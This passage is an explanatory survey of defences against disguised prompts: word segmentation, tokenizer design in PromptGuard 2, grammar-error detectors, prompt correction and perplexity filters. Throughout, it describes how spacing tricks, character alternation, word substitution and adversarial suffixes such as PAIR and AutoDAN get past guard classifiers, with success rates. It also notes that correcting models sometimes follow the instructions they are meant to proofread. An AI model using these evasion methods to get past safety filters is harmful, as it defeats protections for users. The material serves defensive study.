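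With bigrams, the program has to store the last word as well as the position. If best(j, i) is the highest score for the first i letters when the last word starts at j, then

best(j, i) = max over k < j of [best(k, j) + log P(s[j..i] | s[k..j])].

The first word has no word before it, so the program uses that word's ordinary probability. The number of lookups rises to about n × L², or 4 million for the prompt of 10,000 letters.

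The larger difficulty is the shortage of data on word pairs. WordSegment's *Python Word Segmentation* describes a free program, based on Norvig's, that contains the 333,000 most common words and the 250,000 most common two-word phrases from a trillion-word collection of web text. Those words could form about 111 billion pairs, so the program has data for only about one in 440,000. For the rest, a segmenter must use the probabilities of single words. Common pairs make up much of ordinary writing, so the pair data still helps, but mostly with familiar phrases.

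WordSegment's data are lowercase and contain no punctuation. A full stop or a capital letter in the middle of a string often marks a boundary, and an operator can split the text there before running the segmenter.

### Letters spaced apart

The opposite disguise puts a space or another separator between all the letters. A program can search for a run of single characters with the same separator between them, delete the separators and segment the result. "P l e a s e s e n d t h e r e p o r t t o d a y" first becomes "pleasesendthereporttoday" and then "please send the report today". If the writer left wider gaps between words, the program can use those gaps as word boundaries instead of guessing. It must therefore look for them before any cleaning step that collapses repeated spaces.

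Bhalerao and colleagues' Alternating Characters Defense automates the detection and joining. It first searches the whole document for alternating spaces and joins neighbouring single characters, so that "send the r e p o r t" becomes "send the report". It then splits the document at the remaining spaces and checks each word for other separators, as in "r-e-p-o-r-t". To find them, it looks for words in which at least half the characters are neither letters nor digits. Every second character in these words is typically the same, and the program deletes it.

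Taken literally, the rule about half of the characters would miss many of these words. A word of n letters has n − 1 separators between its letters, so the separators always make up less than half of the characters. In the researchers' example, "t-e-x-t", three of the seven characters are hyphens. A developer should set a lower threshold or check directly whether every second character is the same.

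The method skips words of fewer than three letters, such as "t-o" and "n-o", because it recognises a pattern only when the separator appears at least twice. A lower limit would cause errors in ordinary text, since "x-ray" and "e-mail" also have a hyphen after a single letter. Joining single characters separated by spaces has a different risk, because "I" and "a" are words. Joining any two neighbours could turn "choose plan A I think" into "choose plan AI think". Requiring a run of at least four single characters would prevent most such mistakes, but it would leave spaced-out words of two or three letters unrepaired.

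Bhalerao and colleagues tested the method on classifiers that detect "engagement bait", Facebook posts that ask readers for likes or comments. They disguised every word longer than two characters in the test posts, choosing at random from ten kinds of alteration. They measured how well each classifier ranked engagement bait above other posts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column shows results after cleaning the posts with both the Alternating Characters Defense and a table of look-alike characters. FastText represents words by short sequences of letters, and this version was trained on 10,000 posts.

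| Classifier | Original posts | Disguised posts | Disguised posts after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on FastText | 0.790 | 0.635 | 0.751 |
| Based on BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 | 0.649 |

Cleaning recovered about three quarters of the loss for FastText and over a third for BERT, and it did not make either classifier worse on the original posts. Training on disguised posts helped far less. A FastText classifier trained on 5,000 disguised and 5,000 original posts scored only 0.649 on disguised posts.

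The researchers always applied the two kinds of cleaning together, so the separate contribution of the Alternating Characters Defense is unknown. That defense was meant to handle three of the ten alterations, and the look-alike table was meant to handle two. The researchers also left words of one or two letters undisguised, so the test did not measure how much skipping them weakens the defense.

### Spaces in the wrong places

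Random spaces, as in "plea sesend there port", usually leave fragments longer than one letter, which the Alternating Characters Defense does not join. For text split this way, Bhalerao and colleagues relied on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. They trained the embeddings so that an altered word would get numbers similar to those of the original.

These embeddings handled random spaces worst. The researchers divided the distance between a broken word and its original by the average distance between two random words. The ratio was 0.502 for words from Facebook posts and 1.036 for words from a dictionary, so a broken dictionary word was no closer to its original than two random words are to each other. The researchers suggest combining neighbouring fragments before computing the embeddings, but leave this to future work.

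A segmenter can rejoin words that have been split by spaces. The simplest method is to delete all the spaces and segment the text again, but this also discards the correct spaces, so a correctly spaced "now here" may become "nowhere". A more careful program treats the existing spaces as evidence. It can use the noisy-channel method from spelling correction, multiplying the probability of a sequence of words by the probability that someone who meant those words would space them as in the text.

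For example, the program may have to decide whether "there port" was originally "the report". Suppose the word probabilities are 0.05 for "the", 0.0002 for "report", 0.002 for "there" and 0.00005 for "port". Multiplying them makes "the report" 100 times as probable as "there port". But choosing "the report" means assuming two errors, a missing space and an added one. If each error divides the score by 1,000, "there port" scores far higher and the text stays as it is. If each error divides the score by only 5, "the report" scores four times as high as "there port" and replaces it.

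The right penalty depends on how often users misplace spaces, which attackers do far more often than ordinary typists. An operator could keep the penalty high by default and lower it for prompts in which other checks have found signs of tampering.

### Tokenizers as word segmenters

A Unigram tokenizer divides strings into pieces in almost the same way as a scored segmenter. Each word or word fragment in its vocabulary has a score, the logarithm of its probability, and the tokenizer chooses the division with the highest total. Chester (2025), in *Tokenization Confusion*, examined the Unigram tokenizer of PromptGuard 2, Meta's guard classifier. In that tokenizer, "their" has a score of −9.81, or a probability of about one in 18,000.

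Byte-pair encoding (BPE) repeats the merges from its training in order, starting with the lowest-ranked pair, rather than comparing complete ways of dividing the text. Chester traces the word "hello" through the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen 2 language models.

| Pieces | Possible merges and their ranks | Merge chosen |
|---|---|---|
| h, e, l, l, o | he 383, el 301, ll 654, lo 385 | el |
| h, el, l, o | hel 49122, ell 613, lo 385 | lo |
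| h, el, lo | hel 49122, ello 4791 | ello |
| h, ello | hello 14990 | hello |

BPE never undoes a merge. Suppose a BPE tokenizer receives "thereport" and its list places the merge that produces "there" before the one that produces "report". Once the tokenizer has used the letters "re" in "there", it can no longer build "report", so it outputs "there" and "port". With the word probabilities from the previous example, a Unigram tokenizer would compare both divisions and choose "the" and "report".

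An attack published in 2025 misled classifiers with BPE tokenizers but not those with Unigram tokenizers. In BPE, a small change to the text can trigger a different early merge, which prevents the tokenizer from building a word the classifier has learned to recognise. A Unigram tokenizer finds the best division of the whole string, which usually still includes the familiar word.

Altered spacing also made the first version of PromptGuard, a classifier with a Unigram tokenizer, miss almost every attack in a 2024 test described in SC Media's *Meta’s PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say*. DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard*, the documentation of a software library that can run the classifier, describes a temporary fix in which a function removes only the spaces that break up larger tokens before classification. Meta now advises developers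 to move to PromptGuard 2.

Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the documentation for the larger model, lists a modified tokenizer among the changes and describes it as a defence against fragmented tokens and inserted spaces, but does not explain the modification. Chester found the details in the model's configuration file. The tokenizer deletes every space, applies the Unicode normalisation NFKC, and deletes spaces again before dividing the text. The second deletion is probably there because NFKC turns several special spaces, such as the no-break space, into ordinary ones.

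As a result, "send the report", "sendthereport" and "s e n d t h e r e p o r t" all produce the same tokens, so adding, removing or moving ordinary spaces cannot change the classifier's answer. Few defences against disguised text offer such a firm guarantee, and this one requires almost no computation.

Without spaces, the tokenizer also has to recover word boundaries in benign text. In one of Chester's examples, it split "and refuse" into "andre" and "fuse", and "in any" into "ina" and "ny". A likely cause is that the vocabulary marks many entries as the beginning of a word, and the tokenizer can hardly use those entries when no spaces show where words begin. Chester's tests show that wrong splits can change the classification. Most of the open models that PromptGuard 2 might protect use BPE and keep the spaces, so they would still receive "and refuse" as two ordinary words.

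Meta attributes PromptGuard 2's higher detection rate to a change in the training objective and does not report a separate test of the tokenizer. An operator therefore cannot tell from the published results how much the new tokenizer helps against altered spacing, or how much it reduces accuracy on ordinary prompts.

A separate segmenter avoids some of these problems. It can use a vocabulary of whole words, bigrams and the user's own spaces. But it loses the guarantee that differently spaced versions of the same sentence will be divided the same way.

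### Word-break as a defence for filters

Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, proposed the word-break algorithm as a defence for hate speech filters. They first measured the damage that missing spaces can do, using 20,705 Twitter posts from 2014 and 2015. One of the filters they tested was Perspective API, an online Google service that rates a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1.

Kahu and Ahuja counted a post as toxic if it scored above 0.66. Removing all the spaces moved 79.8% of the posts in the dataset out of that category, although some may have dropped only to the next one, "maybe toxic", which started at 0.33. The service returned no score for a further 3.6%. HateSonar, an open-source classifier that runs on the user's own machine, was less affected, and 48.3% of the posts changed category. They suspect that the filters treated each joined post as one unfamiliar word.

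To counter this, they suggest running the word-break algorithm on a post before the filter scores it. They give the running time as proportional to the number of characters multiplied by the length of the longest dictionary word, and note that the algorithm may return several possible sentences. They did not test the defence, so it is unknown how many of the posts the filter would have classified as toxic again.

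The measurements may also be out of date. The paper cites nothing later than 2019, which suggests that the experiments took place around then. A current guard classifier splits an unfamiliar string into smaller tokens and can learn something from each, so missing spaces may harm it less than they harmed the filters in this study.

Later studies that test word segmentation on prompts to language models are hard to find. The decoding layer that Yang and colleagues placed in front of Llama Guard 3 comes close, but it has no step for restoring missing spaces.

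A researcher could fill this gap with a simple experiment that runs the same guard on harmful and harmless prompts in their original form, with the spaces removed, and with the spaces restored by segmentation. The detection rates would show how much of the loss segmentation recovers, and the false positive rates would show whether wrong divisions cause new errors. Repeating the test with randomly placed spaces would be especially useful, since the Alternating Characters Defense leaves that case open.

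### Misspellings, names and other languages

An attacker can misspell words and remove the spaces as well. In "plaesesnedthereprot", a segmenter finds few of the intended words, and a spelling corrector does not know which letters belong together. A program can solve both problems at once by allowing each substring to be a misspelling of some word w:

best(i) = max over j and w of [best(j) + log P(w) + log P(s[j..i] | w)].

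The last term is the error probability from the noisy-channel method. A string of 24 letters has 300 substrings. If the program also looks up every string one edit away from each of them, the number of lookups rises to about 148,000. A computer can still do this quickly, but the program finds many more false matches, especially for short substrings. Bhalerao and colleagues counted 26 words in their English list that are one character away from "like".

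Errors can also cross a word boundary. If someone swaps the last letter of "send" with the first letter of "the" and removes the space, the result is "sentdhe". The program can divide this into "sent" and "dhe" and correct the second word to "the". Because "sent the" requires only one replaced letter and both words are common, the program is likely to accept this repair. A reader of the repaired text would then think the request was about something already done.

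The segmenter may split a correctly spelled name, new word or rare technical term into ordinary words if its dictionary lacks the term, as happened with "Brelmark". Operators can reduce this risk by adding the terms their guard needs to recognise and the names of their own products to the dictionary. Legitimate text also contains strings without spaces, such as web addresses, file names and variable names in code. Segmenting these could break a user's program, so only the guard's extra copy of the text should go through the segmenter.

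Text that mixes languages needs more than one dictionary. An English segmenter can divide the French "lechatnoir" ("le chat noir", the black cat) into "lech at noir", because all three are English dictionary words. A program can instead segment the string once with each language's data and compare the scores. This works for a message entirely in French, but not for one that changes language halfway through. To handle such changes, the program can choose a language for each word and subtract a penalty from the score at every switch. Without the penalty, the combined dictionary would allow many accidental mixtures, since short strings are often words in several languages.

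Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not normally put spaces between words, so a check that flags long strings without spaces would flag ordinary messages in these languages. The program therefore has to identify the script first. It can still use a dictionary and word probabilities to divide the text, but ambiguous word boundaries are normal in these languages. The Thai string "ตากลม" means "round eyes" if the boundary comes after the second letter, and "exposed to the wind" if it comes after the third.

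Deleting spaces does less harm in these languages because spaces never marked most word boundaries. Meta evaluated PromptGuard 2 in eight languages, including Thai, but published only a combined multilingual score for each model, 0.995 for the larger and 0.942 for the smaller, where 1 is perfect. These scores do not show whether the tokenizer works better or worse for Thai than for English.

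## Checking grammar to detect manipulated text

The sentence "please send a reports today" contains no spelling or spacing errors, but someone could produce it by replacing two words of a correct sentence. To detect this, a program has to examine how the words fit together. Grammar software can do this in four ways, each with a different kind of output.

| Method | Possible output for "Please send a reports today" |
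|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | An error at "a reports", with its category and suggested replacements |
| Parsing | A diagram of the sentence, with "send" as the main verb |
| Acceptability classifier | A score, such as 0.2 out of 1 |
| Error correction | "Please send the report today", with two words changed |

### Matching hand-written rules

LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program that operators can run on their own machines, has thousands of rules for English. It splits a text into sentences and the sentences into words, then looks up each word's possible parts of speech and removes those that do not fit the neighbouring words. It then compares the sentence with the pattern in every rule.

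| Word | Possible readings | Reading kept |
|---|---|---|
| please | verb, interjection | interjection |
| send | verb | verb |
| a | article | article |
| reports | plural noun, verb | plural noun |
| today | noun, adverb | adverb |

A simplified rule for this sentence would look for "a" or "an" directly before a plural noun, with an exception when another noun follows, because "a sports car" is correct. If the program had kept the noun reading of "today", the exception would have applied and the program would have missed the error. When a rule matches, LanguageTool reports the position, the category, a short explanation and any suggested replacements, in this case "a report" or "reports".

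*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example of this rule. An attack had changed "A grating, emaciated flick" in a film review to "A grates, lanky flick". LanguageTool marked "a grates" and suggested "a grate", "a gratis" or "grates". None of these restores "grating", so the checker detected the change but could not reverse it.

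Rules find only the errors that somebody anticipated, so LanguageTool also uses statistics to find uncommon sequences of words, and a language model to find words that people often confuse. The rules also depend on recognising the words. If someone writes "a rep0rts", the dictionary has no entry for the second word, so the program may not identify it as a plural noun, in which case the rule cannot match. The grammar check should therefore come after character cleaning and spelling correction.

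### Parsing

A parser works out the structure of a sentence. The most common type today, a dependency parser, links every word except one to the word it depends on. In "we compare the figures", both "we" and "figures" depend on "compare", and "the" depends on "figures". "Compare" depends on no other word, so it is the root of the tree.

It would be convenient if a parser simply failed on text that has no structure. Some older parsers with hand-written grammars did fail, but they also failed on many honest sentences whose constructions the grammar did not cover. Modern parsers learn from examples and choose the most probable tree T for a sentence s:

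T* = argmax over T of P(T | s).

A string of n words has n^(n−1) possible dependency trees, or 625 for five words. The probabilities of these trees add up to 1 for every string, including gibberish, so the parser always has a most probable tree to return. Every sentence in the training data has a tree, so the parser never learns to report that a string has none. Given "vora lamp tick send today", it might make "send" the root and attach the other four words to it.

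A low probability for the winning tree is not a reliable sign of gibberish either, because ordinary ambiguous sentences such as "I saw the man with the telescope" also spread the probability across several trees. A parser could instead estimate the joint probability of the tree and the words. That would be low for gibberish, but it would mostly measure how unusual the words are, much as perplexity does.

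A parser is more useful for finding particular constructions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses one to look for commands, because attackers often phrase prompt injections as commands. If the root of a sentence is a verb without a subject, as in "Leave the UK", the program marks it as a command. It also marks any verbs joined to that one, and phrases with "let's". The program treats a text with more than one command as an injection.

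This rule makes some sense in that study, where the ordinary inputs are people's opinions. But most legitimate chatbot prompts are commands, and a single prompt can contain two, as in "Summarise this letter and translate it into French".

### Acceptability classifiers

An acceptability classifier learns from sentences that people have marked as acceptable or unacceptable. The best-known collection for English, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, contains about 10,600 example sentences from linguistics books and articles. The classifier gives each new sentence a score, usually between 0 and 1. It can detect errors that no written rule covers, but the score does not show where the error is or what kind it is.

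Linguists' example sentences are short and neatly written, and the ungrammatical ones usually contain a single, deliberate error. They include no random strings, program code or hurried chat messages, so a classifier trained on them gives such text unpredictable scores.

Prompts also tend to be longer than one sentence, so the program has to combine the sentences' scores. An average can hide one strange sentence among many normal ones. Using the lowest score avoids this, but makes false alarms more likely for long prompts. If 2% of unmanipulated sentences score below the threshold and the errors are independent, a prompt of 20 such sentences has a 33% chance of containing at least one that scores below it (1 − 0.98^20).

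### Measuring the amount of correction

Grammatical error correction models take a text and return a corrected version. A program can compare the two and divide the number of changed words by the number of words in the text. Changing "a reports" to "the report" in a five-word sentence gives a score of 40 changes per 100 words. But the model could also have deleted "a" and left "reports", which is only one change. The score therefore depends on which valid correction the model returns.

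General language models can check grammar with suitable instructions. *Explanation based In-Context Demonstrations Retrieval for Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) prompts a model to find errors, explain them using grammar rules and correct them. If a text mixes languages, the model should apply each language's rules separately. This could help with honest multilingual prompts, in which an English rule checker would flag many errors.

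Language models used as correctors often reword sentences that were already correct, which inflates the score of unmanipulated text. They may also follow the text instead of correcting it, because the text is itself a set of instructions. A model that receives "write a poem about teh sea" may write the poem, and the program would then count almost every word as changed.

### A detector that counts errors

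Rule-based checkers are the easiest to turn into a detector because they sort errors into categories. The simplest score is

100 × (number of counted errors) / (number of words).

How well an error count detects manipulation depends heavily on which errors it includes. *Profiling German Text Simplification with Interpretable Model-Fingerprints* (2026) lists several of LanguageTool's categories, including typing errors, confused words, capitalisation, greetings in letters, fixed expressions and style. Honest users make many of these errors, so a high count is weak evidence of manipulation. An operator can run the checker on a sample of harmless prompts and exclude the categories that are common there. The remaining errors are mostly ones that fluent writers rarely make, such as "to compared" or "a reports".

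The following three versions of a harmless request each have 20 words.

- **Normal:** Could you send me the report today? I want to compare it with the figures that we collected last month.
- **Careless:** could you send me teh report today i want to compare it with the figures that we colected last month
- **Manipulated:** Could you sends me a reports today? I want to compared it with the figures that we collecting last month.

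The careless version has two misspellings, two missing capitals and two missing punctuation marks. The manipulated version has four wrong word forms: "sends", "reports", "compared" and "collecting". The scores below assume that the checker finds all of these errors.

| Version | All errors | Per 100 words | Counted errors | Per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careless | 6 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
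| Manipulated | 4 | 20 | 4 | 20 |

With a threshold of 10, the detector flags only the manipulated version. If it counted every error, the careless version would have a higher count than the manipulated one.

The score is unstable for short prompts, since one error in five words gives a score of 20. A developer can require at least two counted errors before the detector flags anything. For long prompts, the score can be too low, since four errors in 500 words give only 0.8.

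Leaving out the common categories also narrows what the detector can find. Look-alike letters, digits inside words and ordinary misspellings mostly count as spelling errors, which it now ignores. Much of a gibberish suffix such as "]] lamp;; vora {= tickQ" also counts as spelling errors, and the rest is mostly strange punctuation. The detector is best suited to attacks that replace whole words with other real words. People learning English also write "to compared" and "we collecting", so they would be among the first honest users it falsely flags.

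### Evidence from attacks on text classifiers

Three studies ran the grammar checker LanguageTool on texts manipulated to mislead classifiers, such as those that label film reviews as positive or negative. The attacks replaced words, mostly with near-synonyms, until the classifier's output changed. None of the studies tested prompts to language models or used LanguageTool to filter text before it reached a classifier.

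Morris and colleagues examined two automated attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, on film and business reviews. LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's changes and 32% of GeneticAttack's. The attacks made some errors that people rarely make much more common. The paper mentions six categories of error that were at least ten times as frequent after the attacks, but its table lists seven. The counts below come from 3,115 pairs of original and altered texts.

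| Error | Original texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb form after "to" ("to knew") | 2 | 123 |
| Pronoun followed by an "-ing" form ("we wanting") | 3 | 112 |
| "A" before a plural ("a grates") | 20 | 294 |
| Wrong verb form after a verb such as "can't" ("can't compares") | 25 | 328 |
| Noun directly after a pronoun ("it game") | 6 | 73 |
| Missing or misspelled verb ("we can appreciative it") | 4 | 46 |
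| Wrong verb form after a pronoun ("they does") | 7 | 78 |

These figures support the idea of counting only selected categories. The seven categories account for 67 errors in the original texts and 1,054 in the altered ones. A detector that flagged every text containing any of these errors would have caught at most 34% of the altered texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.2% of the originals. It would have reached those limits only if no text contained more than one of the errors. The difference between original and altered texts would probably be smaller on new texts, because the researchers chose the categories after seeing the results.

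Longer texts contained more new errors. TextFooler introduced errors in 61.2% of Yelp business reviews but in only 28.3% of single sentences from film reviews. A grammar checker would therefore often find no new errors in a manipulated prompt of one or two sentences.

An attacker can also run the grammar checker. Morris and colleagues built a stricter version of TextFooler that rejected any replacement that introduced a new grammatical error or changed the meaning too much. It succeeded in 5 to 15% of cases, compared with 85 to 95% for the original. Nearly all of this drop came from the limits on changes in meaning. Removing only the grammar check raised the success rate by just 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points, so avoiding new grammatical errors barely reduced the attack's success.

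*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) compared automated attacks with human ones. The researchers asked 43 online workers to replace single words in film reviews until a classifier changed its answer, while keeping the meaning and grammar intact. The workers saw the classifier's response after every change. The researchers then ran four automated attacks on the same 170 reviews. They ignored capitalisation errors because the reviews were all in lower case.

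| Author of the changes | Average errors per review | Reviews with more errors than the original |
|---|---|---|
| None (original reviews) | 10.8 | – |
| Human workers | 11.2 | 34.7% |
| SememePSO | 11.0 | 22.4% |
| Genetic | 11.1 | 37.1% |
| TextFooler | 11.7 | 56.5% |
| BAE | 15.0 | 92.4% |

The last column makes grammar checking look more promising than it is, because it compares each text's errors with those in the original, which a filter never has. A filter can only count the errors in the text it receives, and the original reviews already contained an average of almost 11. The count also varied widely between reviews, with a standard deviation of 5.7.

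If the error counts followed a bell curve, a threshold of about 24 errors would wrongly flag 1% of the original reviews. It would catch roughly 7% of the reviews altered by BAE and 1.5% of those altered by TextFooler, which is barely better than flagging at random. Dividing the count by the number of words and leaving out common errors should improve on this, since much of the variation probably comes from review length and careless writing. Mozes and colleagues did not test either change.

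*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) surveyed 378 people about reviews of up to 50 words, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks. LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts. When people saw the altered texts alone, they reported errors in 38.9% of them, about twice as many. When they compared the altered texts with the originals, they reported that the attack had introduced errors in 40.6% of cases, but this figure is less comparable with LanguageTool's because it covers only introduced errors.

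The human answers are an imperfect standard because 59 of the participants had only limited working proficiency in English. As an attack replaced more words, LanguageTool found more errors, but people reported fewer. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that automated checks cannot replace human judgements of grammar.

In the same survey, people suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear. A grammar checker does not measure clarity. One attack in the study by Morris and colleagues turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which breaks no rule of grammar.

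### The missing tests on prompts

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well error counts or acceptability scores separate harmful prompts to language models from harmless ones. Developers do not seem to rely on these measures. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that every widely used prompt-injection detector it examined used some combination of hand-written text patterns, trained classifiers and comparison with known attacks.

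The results on reviews may not carry over to prompts. Word-replacement attacks damage grammar because they must keep most of the original text and can only replace single words. Someone writing a jailbreak is free to have a language model compose the whole prompt in perfect English, so a grammar checker would probably do worse on such prompts than it did on the altered reviews. Early adversarial suffixes had no grammar at all, and a checker could do better on gibberish like this if it counted spelling and punctuation errors.

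### Correcting a prompt before judging it

A defence can correct the prompt before judging it, instead of counting its errors. Correction may make a disguised request readable to the guard classifier. It may also break an adversarial suffix, because even small changes to the suffix's tokens can stop it from working.

Giving the guard the corrected copy is enough for a disguised request. But a suffix acts on the main model, so it will still work unless that model also receives the corrected text.

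In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) tested spelling and grammar correction against suffix attacks and two kinds of readable attack, PAIR and AutoDAN. In one version of their defence, the main model corrects the prompt several times, producing copies that may differ slightly, and then answers each copy. Another model decides whether each answer is a refusal, and the defence returns a random answer from the larger group.

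The vote matters because a single correction can fail. For example, if an attack works on 30% of the corrected copies, it wins a majority of five copies only 16% of the time. If it works on 70% of them, however, voting raises its success rate to 84%. (Both figures assume that the copies succeed or fail independently.)

The table shows the attack success rate without the defence and with it, on 50 harmful requests.

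| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish suffix | 100% → 14% | 92% → 0% | not tested |
| PAIR | 100% → 52% | 86% → 60% | 92% → 62% |
| AutoDAN | 100% → 50% | 76% → 28% | 58% → 10% |

Correction stopped most of the suffixes. It also weakened readable attacks, but the reason is less clear because they contain few errors. The vote may partly explain it, since an attack that works only some of the time is usually outvoted.

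The attacks in these tests were prepared against models without the defence. When PAIR and AutoDAN could adjust their prompts to the defended model, correction helped far less. AutoDAN's success rate on Vicuna fell only from 90% to 84%, and PAIR's on GPT-3.5 from 52% to 50%. The researchers did not run this test with gibberish suffixes, so the results of 14% and 0% apply only to attackers who do not expect the correction.

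Correction also made the models' answers worse for honest users. On ordinary instructions, GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answers to a reference model's 86.9% of the time without correction and 81.9% with it. For Llama 2, the share fell from 90.4% to 80.1%. Llama 2's success rate at meeting exact requirements, such as writing in lower case, also fell from 44.7% to 29.7%.

In one published example, the corrector introduced an error. The prompt asked for a film review "in English and all lower case", and the corrector changed "English" to "english". The model may have started to follow the instruction it was supposed to proofread.

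*AutoJailbreak* (Lu, Yan et al., 2024) tested a simpler version with only one corrected copy. A language model was instructed to correct all grammatical errors in the prompt, keep the correct sentences and return nothing else. On suffix attacks against Llama 2, the success rate fell from 100% to 3.6%. Llama 2 refused to answer 60.7% of the corrected prompts and gave off-topic answers to another 35.7%. These percentages are all multiples of 1/28, so the test probably used only 28 prompts, one of which still succeeded.

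The off-topic answers suggest that correction often changed the request as well as the suffix. This does no harm if the request is dangerous, but an honest user with a messy prompt might get an off-topic answer too.

The researchers tested correction against four groups of readable attacks on eight models. It lowered the attacks' success rate in 20 of the 32 combinations, left it unchanged in one and raised it in 11. One of the 11 increases may be a misprint, because the percentages reported for that test without a defence do not add up to 100. In the worst case, the success rate on Qwen rose from 50.2% to 83.3%.

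Lu and colleagues do not explain these increases. Better grammar may not be the cause, since summarising the prompts instead of correcting them raised the success rate on Qwen almost as much, to 80.4%. Having a model rewrite the prompt may have been enough. The language model that judged whether attacks had succeeded was also unreliable, recognising only 65% of successful jailbreaks in a separate check.

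*AutoJailbreak* uses correction as one part of a larger defence. A language model first labels each prompt as benign or malicious, and only those it labels malicious go on to the correction step. This saves benign prompts from unnecessary changes, but it is the wrong order for disguised text, because a prompt that misleads the first model reaches the main model uncorrected.

Both studies gave the corrected prompt to the main model rather than to a guard classifier, and the attack success rate fell largely because the model then refused. The models were from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

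Correcting grammar always risks changing the meaning. "Dont send report client" could mean "don't send the report to the client" or "don't send the client's report". A corrector usually returns only one version, so the guard and the main model get no indication that there was another.

Correcting gibberish can create new instructions. A corrector might turn the harmless example "please send the report today ]] lamp;; vora {= tickQ" into "please send the report today and include the lamp and the ticket". Ji and colleagues found that such additions can reflect the original suffix. They showed people an answer from Vicuna and corrected versions of two prompts that made the same request but had different suffixes. People identified the prompt that had led to the answer 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With full paraphrases instead of corrections, they reached 74%. Some suffixes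 that look like gibberish therefore seem to contain fragments of meaning that the model uses, such as a tone or a format for the answer.

As with other uncertain repairs, the guard should check both the original and the corrected text, because correction may have turned a disguised request or the hidden content of a suffix into plain instructions. If the guard rejects either version, the main model should receive neither.

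### What counts as a grammatical error

All of these methods assume a standard of correct grammar that a text can violate. Morris and colleagues avoid having to define one by checking whether each altered text is less grammatical than its original. A filter has no original to compare against, so it needs an absolute standard. A reasonable definition of a grammar violation is a place where a text breaks a rule that fluent writers of the same variety of the language normally follow in the same kind of text. The language variety and the kind of text both matter because many honest prompts break the rules of standard written English.

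| Honest text | What a checker might report | Why it is not a violation |
|---|---|---|
| She be working Saturdays | Wrong verb form | In African American English, "be" marks a regular activity |
| The car needs washed | Missing "to be" | Normal in Scotland and parts of the United States |
| Report for Monday? | No verb | Fragments are common in messages |
| Send report. Copy Anna. | Missing articles | Short commands often omit them |
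| eggs, milk, 2 lemons | No verb | A list does not need one |
| for item in orders: print(item) | Several errors | It is program code |
| Correct this: "He don't like it." | Wrong verb form | The user quotes the error in order to ask about it |

The last example is a particular problem because many people use language models to correct their writing, and a detector that blocks faulty grammar would block their requests.

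A program can handle some of these cases by leaving code, lists and quotations out of the count and by using rules for the right language. LanguageTool has settings for several national standards, such as British and Australian English, but not for dialects such as African American English. Leaving out parts of a prompt also gives attackers a place to hide text, so those parts still need other checks.

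Dialect and learners' English are harder to handle because the unusual forms occur in ordinary sentences. A detector could compare a prompt with the same user's earlier messages instead of a general standard. Someone who regularly writes "we collecting" would then not be flagged for writing it again, but a sudden change might warrant review. The operator would have to store information about each user's writing, and the method does not help with a user's first message.

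## Measuring unnatural text without grammar rules

With statistical measures, an operator doesn't have to list grammar rules or dialects, or decide which rules apply to a text. These measures treat a text as suspicious if it would have been rare in the data that a language model or tokenizer learned from. Honest text can also be rare, so they can flag it by mistake.

### Perplexity

A language model gives every token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, it is

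perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ log p(x_i | x₁ … x_(i−1))].

The formula averages the logarithms of the probabilities, reverses the sign and exponentiates the result. A perplexity of 27 means that the model's average uncertainty at each step equals that of a choice among 27 equally likely tokens. The probabilities below are invented.

| Sentence | Probabilities of the five tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
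| please send the report today | 0.01, 0.05, 0.3, 0.01, 0.05 | 27 |
| please send a reports today | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.00001, 0.02 | 158 |

The second sentence scores higher because "reports" rarely follows "send a" in the model's training data, even though the model has no built-in rule about articles and plurals. A rare but correct name in the same position could raise the score just as much.

The simplest filter flags a prompt if the perplexity of the whole prompt is above a threshold. This works badly when a short piece of gibberish follows a long ordinary text. For example, if a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 5,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only 35.

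A windowed filter calculates the perplexity of each short window of text and flags the prompt if any window scores above the threshold. In the example, a window of 10 tokens inside the suffix scores 5,000. If the windows don't overlap, one may contain five ordinary tokens and five from the suffix, and score only 316. Overlapping windows make it more likely that at least one lies entirely inside the suffix.

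The threshold depends on the model that calculates the perplexity. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) includes a short program that flags prompts whose perplexity under DistilGPT2, a small free model, is above 90. The four test prompts scored 40.52, 78.78, 101.93 and 122.48, so the program flagged the last two. The paper uses 90 for simplicity and recommends using the highest perplexity in the training texts instead. But one very odd text can make that maximum far too high. A threshold set above the scores of 99% or 99.9% of harmless texts is less sensitive to a single outlier.

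### The first tests against adversarial suffixes

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of filter on five chat models, most with about 7 billion parameters. Each model calculated the perplexity of its own prompts. The attacks added a gibberish suffix of 20 tokens to harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. Without a filter, they succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna and 96% of the time on Guanaco. The whole-prompt filter caught all the attacks on four of the models and 99% of those on the fifth. The windowed filter, with windows of 10 tokens, caught all the attacks on all five models.

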